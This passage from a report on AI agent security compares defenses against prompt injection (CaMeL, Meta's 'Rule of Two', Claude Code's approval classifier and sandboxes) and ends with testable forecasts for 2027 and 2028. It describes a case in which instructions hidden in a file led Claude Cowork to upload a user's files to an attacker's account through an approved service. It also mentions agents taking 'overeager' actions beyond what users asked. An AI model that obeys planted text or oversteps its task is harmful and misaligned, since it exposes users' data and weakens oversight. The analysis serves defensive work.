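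CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is one of the strictest designs. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an agenda to the client named in some meeting notes.

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: read the notes, find the client's address, send the agenda.
2. A second model reads the notes and returns the address. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the notes cannot make it do anything else.
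3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before the agenda goes out, the software checks a rule about who may receive it. It can block the message or ask the user.

Text in the notes can't add a step to the program, but it can still supply a false address, so the last check matters. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an agent without it. It also processed nearly three times as much text. Somebody has to write the rules, and the design suits fixed tasks better than open-ended work, where the agent has to read something before deciding what to do next. This is a serious drawback because open-ended work is what people want autonomous agents for.

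Meta's "Rule of Two", also from 2025, is simpler. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. Copilot, which EchoLeak targeted, would have broken the rule because it had all three. The rule is advice to designers, so it has no success rate. Its drawback is that useful jobs requiring all three abilities can't be fully automated.

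The rule also has gaps. An agent with no private data can still cause harm if it reads a stranger's text and can delete files. Memory makes it harder to define a session, because an agent could read a malicious page on Monday and open private files on Tuesday with the attacker's text still in its notes. Designers would have to treat those notes as untrusted for the rule to work.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude goes beyond what the user asked for. The 17% figure does not measure missed hijacks, because no attacker designed those actions to look harmless. Auto mode did much better in Anthropic's browser tests, but those tests used old attacks. Because the classifier is itself a model, Anthropic recommends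 it as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

Claude Code's sandbox cut approval requests by 84% because the agent can work freely inside it, so users can give the remaining requests more attention. Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's detailed description of its sandboxes because other vendors seldom explain theirs well enough for outsiders to judge them.

A sandbox can still fail if an attacker can use something it permits. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen. The machine could contact few outside services, but it needed access to Anthropic. An outside researcher hid instructions in a file, along with a key to the researcher's own Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to that account, and the sandbox allowed the upload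 because the destination was on the approved list. The EchoLeak and Comment and Control attacks had exploited approved services in much the same way. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the key issued to that virtual machine.

Isolation also made Cowork harder to supervise. A company's security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators had to examine records afterwards. Isolating an agent can therefore reduce D but make a hijack harder to detect.

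These design measures best fit the evidence from repairs, because several changes that removed an action have no known bypass. But people buy autonomous agents to do more, so resistance to hijacking still matters for the actions that remain.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most published forecasts are reasonable but so general that almost any outcome would fit them. *5 Bold Predictions for AI Agent Security in 2027* (Jungco, 2026) collects experts' expectations on subjects from rogue agents to gaps in cyber insurance. Anthropic expects poisoned memory and misplaced trust between agents to become larger problems, and OpenAI expects to work on prompt injection "for years to come".

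The evidence supports some more specific predictions. Each depends on a condition, and outsiders could tell if it turned out to be wrong.

| By the end of | If | Then | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Testers replay the attacks of 2026 on new flagship models | Attacks succeed at most half as often as on the same company's 2026 flagship | Most companies' rates fall by less than half |
| 2027 | Testers train a new attacker against those models and switch off outside safeguards | It breaches most scenarios within 200 attempts each | It breaches fewer than a quarter |
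| 2027 | Assistants can still save memories after reading outside text | Researchers show delayed hijacks in products from at least three large vendors | Several teams try, and fewer than three vendors are affected |
| 2027 | More agents run in sandboxes with lists of approved services | Most published data thefts from those agents use an approved service | Most send data directly to a server that is not on the list |
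| 2027 | Vendors warn their agents about self-copying instructions | No such instruction spreads across two or more organisations without help from ordinary malware | Investigators confirm a case |
| 2028 | Millions of people let agents make payments without approval | Investigators confirm thefts of money through planted text | Banks and vendors examine disputed agent payments and find none |

The first two predictions are the safest because both results already occurred in 2026, when newer models resisted old attacks better but a stronger attacker still succeeded. If a newly trained attacker failed in most scenarios, that would be the best evidence yet that successful attacks on models were becoming scarce and not just harder to find.

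The prediction about self-copying instructions is much less certain. It relies on experiments with models that vendors have since replaced, and a single widely used agent that lets outsiders edit its standing instructions could prove it wrong. The payment prediction is also uncertain, since criminals may still find it easier to deceive the account holder than the agent. But a lack of cases would be informative, because theft of money is hard to miss.

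A vendor could test the harm model by publishing the number of confirmed hijacks per million runs and how often its agents encountered planted instructions. If exposures grew tenfold and hijacks per million runs still fell, resistance would be improving faster than autonomy was adding risk. Benchmark scores are not enough to test the model, because they measure only S, and only for the attackers the testers used.
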